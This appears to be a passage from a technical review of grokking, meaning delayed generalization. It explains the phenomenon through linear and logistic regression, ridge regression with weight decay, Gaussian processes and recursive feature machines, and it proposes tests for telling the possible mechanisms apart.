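A linear classifier can generalize late in both loss and accuracy. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) trains one on n examples with the logistic loss and no weight decay. One input coordinate determines the class, and the other D contain strong noise.

Let B be the useful coordinate's contribution to the classifier's score for the correct class, and S the typical size of the noise contribution. For a new input, the noise is as likely to raise this score as to lower it, so test accuracy depends only on B/S and reaches 95% when B is about 1.6 times S.

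Whether the classifier eventually generalizes depends on D/n. Wendel's theorem, a geometric result, implies that the noise alone can separate the two classes in a large training set if D/n is above 1/2, but not if it is below. Above 1/2, B and S grow together and test accuracy levels off below 100%. Below 1/2, S settles at a finite value while B keeps growing like log t, so test accuracy approaches 100%.

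The delay appears just below the limit, where the final value of S is very large. If the noise is strong, S gets there quickly, and B then needs an exponentially long time to outgrow it. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model that has only two training points, in which S settles at

log(1/(1 − 2D/n)) / (2(1 − D/n))

Here D/n is just an adjustable parameter. The final S is 3.8 at D/n = 0.49 and 6.2 at D/n = 0.499. For 95% accuracy, B has to reach 6.3 in the first case and 10.2 in the second, and the second takes about 50 times as long. Both conditions are necessary, because close to the limit but with weak noise, B stays ahead of S and there is no long delay.

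As in the polynomial model of Kumar and colleagues, Beck and colleagues also saw the test loss rise before it fell. They conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points, where the fitting and generalizing solutions exchange stability and training slows down.

### A model that changes the strength of one feature

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that falls between these linear models and a network that learns features. One "core" input coordinate equals the label times a small number, such as 0.01, and the other coordinates are noise. The model is linear in the input, but the coefficient of the core coordinate is a product of two weights, uv.

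The noise weights quickly fit much of the training set, but the core coefficient grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to both the small signal and its own current size. The delay occurs without weight decay. With 400 examples, 360 noise coordinates and a signal of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 prevented generalization because it shrank the core coefficient faster than the weak signal could increase it.

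The NTK changes in this model because its core part is proportional to u² + v², but the relative change is very small. A rough calculation for the same sizes gives the final core part a Frobenius norm of about 8, compared with about 10,000 for the noise part. Kernel distance would stay close to zero and kernel-label alignment would rise by only about 2%, so training would look lazy throughout by both measures.

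Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may reflect a similar separation between fast and slow learning, but they don't identify their two phases with a transition in the NTK.

### Ridge regression and the initial weights

*To Grok Grokking* proves that grokking, measured in squared loss, can occur in full with fixed features. The model has m features and random initial weights with variance ν². Gradient descent with weight decay fits it to a linear target using n < m training examples.

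The proof splits the weights into a part that affects the training predictions and a part that doesn't. The training data quickly determine the first part. Only weight decay acts on the second, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at every step. Until the second part has shrunk, it adds a random function to the predictions for new inputs.

The bounds and experiments in *To Grok Grokking* agree on how the settings affect each stage:

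| Change | Time to fit the training data | Time to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker weight decay λ | Hardly changes | Grows like 1/λ |
| Fewer training examples | Falls | Hardly changes |
| More features | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Larger initial weights | Grows logarithmically | Grows logarithmically, and by more |

In the standard experiment, n = 100, m = 1,000, ν = 1, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. The bounds imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Tracking the second part of the weights directly puts the latter figure at about 22,500 steps. Since this model has ten times as many features as examples, it is a counterexample to the idea that grokking requires a critical point near the interpolation threshold.

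However, the model "generalizes" here only in a weak sense. The target has a mean square of 0.001 in these experiments, so a model that outputs zero everywhere would meet the test threshold of 0.01. The test loss falls late mainly because the effect of the random initial weights fades, and the model doesn't need to learn much about the target. The theorem has the same limitation whenever the features vary equally in all directions, because the sample size it requires then puts the threshold above the loss of a model that outputs zero.

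The early solution is the fit closest to the initial weights, and the late one is approximately the fit with the smallest weights. The same two criteria appear in the theorems of Lyu and colleagues, but here both solutions use the same features. Starting from zero weights would remove the delay, because the fit closest to the initial weights would also be the one with the smallest weights.

### What a delay of 1/(ηλ) shows

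Kim's linear model makes this slow process more precise. Kim calls the weight directions that change predictions for new inputs, but not for the training data, the grokking subspace, and proves that no other directions invisible to the training data matter for the late fall in test loss. Gradient descent with momentum β shrinks the weights in this subspace to a small size s in about

((1 − β)/(ηλ)) log(initial size/s)

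steps. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.001 and β = 0.9, reducing them to a hundredth takes about 46,000 steps. If the optimizer instead applies weight decay directly to the weights, bypassing the momentum, the same reduction takes ten times as long.

Because this model's features are fixed, a delay that scales like 1/(ηλ) is not evidence that features changed, as *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* acknowledges. In Kim's modular addition experiment, the delay follows the predicted scaling almost exactly, with a log-log slope of 1.01. But Kim's theory leaves out new directions that feature learning creates, and Kim reports that these matter quantitatively in the same experiment. The scaling can therefore hold even when the fixed-feature explanation is incomplete.

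The log σ factor in the formula of Lyu and colleagues looks more distinctive, but ridge regression has it too.

The two explanations do differ if the network's initial output is zero for every input, as Lyu and colleagues assume. In a homogeneous network, the initial gradient satisfies

∇f(w₀, x) · w₀ = L f(w₀, x) = 0

so the initial weights contribute nothing to the linearized network's predictions, and forgetting them changes nothing. A log σ dependence in such a network would therefore be better evidence for a lazy-to-rich transition. The modular addition runs of Lyu and colleagues did start with zero output, which rules out a forgotten initial function as the cause of their delay.

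### Gaussian processes

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, looked for grokking in several other models, including Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts the output for a new input from the training outputs, using a kernel to measure how similar the inputs are. Training adjusts the kernel's amplitude and its lengthscale, which determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The kernel can therefore change during training, but only in a limited way.

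In one task, a Gaussian process learned to classify inputs by the parity of three bits, with 37 irrelevant random coordinates added. It fitted the training set early and generalized later. Its loss has a term for error and a term that penalizes complexity, and it didn't grok without the complexity term.

Miller and colleagues propose that a model first reaches a complex solution with low error, because such solutions are easy to find, and that the complexity penalty then slowly moves it to a simpler one. Their clearest evidence comes from fitting a Gaussian process to a sine wave. The Gaussian process had only two adjustable kernel parameters, so they could map error and complexity over all settings. Of three starting points, the model grokked only from the one with low error and high complexity.

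They also produced grokking in linear regression, using a training set of two points and adding three spurious features to the useful one. They set the initial weights to 0.9 on the spurious features and 0.0005 on the useful one. Weight decay was again necessary. This run shows that grokking is possible in such a model under very specific conditions, but not that it is common.

Miller and colleagues' explanation is broad enough to cover any model that trades error against complexity, including networks whose weights shrink under weight decay. But they acknowledge that it does not cover delayed generalization without a complexity penalty, as in the examples of Kumar and colleagues and of Levi and colleagues. Their evidence from Gaussian process classification is also hard to interpret. Training changes the standard against which they measure complexity, so complexity values from different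 points in training are not strictly comparable.

Adding irrelevant inputs also lengthened the delay in neural networks. Miller and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on six arithmetic tasks modulo 7, with up to 40 random bits added to each input. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. They speculate that the exponential growth is related to how volumes shrink in high dimensions, but do not derive it.

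### Feature learning without a lazy phase

Other models do learn features late, but not by leaving a lazy phase of gradient descent. Examples include the XOR network and the networks whose NTK moves before generalization begins. Recursive feature machines are a more extreme case, because they are not neural networks and are not trained by gradient descent. According to *To Grok Grokking*, *Emergence in Non-Neural Models* (Mallinar et al., 2024) found that they grok modular arithmetic.

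A recursive feature machine repeats two steps. It fits the training data by kernel regression, then measures how steeply the fitted function changes in each direction of the input. For this it uses the average gradient outer product,

(1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

where the gradients are with respect to the input, not the weights. The machine uses this matrix to stretch the inputs along the directions that mattered, and fits a new kernel regression to the result.

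If the regression has no regularization and its kernel matrix is invertible, every round fits the training data exactly, so only changes in the kernel can improve test accuracy from one round to the next. The residuals are zero after every fit, yet the features keep changing, so they can do so without a slow fit or weight decay.

This counts against the idea that grokking requires gradient descent to leave its linearization, but it fits well with the broader claim that the initial kernel suits the task badly and useful features arrive later. The first round is kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the same kind of solution that a lazy network reaches under squared loss. The lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues suggests that this first solution will be poor on modular addition if the kernel treats all the numbers alike. The bound doesn't apply to later rounds, whose kernels have adapted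 to the training data.

### Are these the same phenomenon?

One could reply that the linear examples only appear to grok because of how accuracy is measured. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to accuracy curves in regression, and it is a good reply to the linear regression result of Levi and colleagues, who themselves call the jump an artefact.

This reply is weaker against the other two linear cases. Ridge regression has a provable delay in squared loss, and logistic regression has a test loss that rises and then falls. One can object that the ridge model learns little about its target, but the logistic classifier learns to rely on the useful coordinate.

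Thresholds also affect how grokking looks in neural networks. *To Grok Grokking* notes that the test loss in regression usually decays smoothly, but the share of predictions within a fixed error shows the familiar plateau and late rise. The paper argues that the plateau in classification is also typically an effect of measuring accuracy. If so, we can't tell from a sudden jump in accuracy whether the network's features are fixed or changing.

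The lazy-to-rich account can also be defended as a partial explanation, since Kumar and colleagues call the transition sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning. This allows for networks that learn features late for other reasons. It does not cover fixed-feature models, which are a larger exception because they generalize late without learning any features.

Nor is the transition always sufficient for better generalization, as the misgrokking experiments of Lyu and colleagues show.

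### Assigning a case to a mechanism

The most direct test of whether a case of grokking depends on feature learning is to train the linearized network alongside the real one, with the same data and weight decay. If both generalize at about the same time, feature learning is not needed to explain the delay. If only the real network ever generalizes, it must have changed its features. For the regression version of modular addition, the lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues largely establishes, without an experiment, that the network must change its features to generalize.

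If both networks generalize but the linearized one does so much later, changing features speed up generalization without being strictly necessary. The model of Gning and Dohmatob is such a case. If its core coefficient starts at 1% of its final value, with the signal, sample size and noise coordinates given earlier and no weight decay, a rough calculation shows that the linearized version takes about 30 times as long to reach 95% test accuracy. This comparison would detect the growing feature that kernel distance and alignment almost miss.

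Kim proposes testing the weight-decay explanation more specifically by rescaling the weights in the grokking subspace, which leaves every training prediction unchanged, and measuring how the delay shifts. In the linear model, doubling these weights should add (1 − β)(log 2)/(ηλ) steps to the delay, or about 6,900 with the settings above. In a nonlinear network, the subspace changes during training, so this estimate holds only approximately and for small changes.

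For linear regression and logistic regression without weight decay, the most informative thing to vary is D/n, the ratio of input dimensions to examples. The delay should grow sharply near D/n = 1 for linear regression and, with strong noise, just below D/n = 1/2 for logistic regression. A delay that persists far from any such value needs another explanation.

Optimizer instability and numerical precision can complicate all these tests. According to *To Grok Grokking*, Thilak and colleagues attribute grokking to cyclic instabilities of adaptive optimizers, while Prieto and colleagues find that rounding errors in the softmax can prevent grokking when there is no regularization. Instability of adaptive optimizers cannot be the general cause, since Kumar and colleagues observe grokking with plain gradient descent. Repeating a run with plain gradient descent and higher numerical precision would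 show whether either effect matters in that run.
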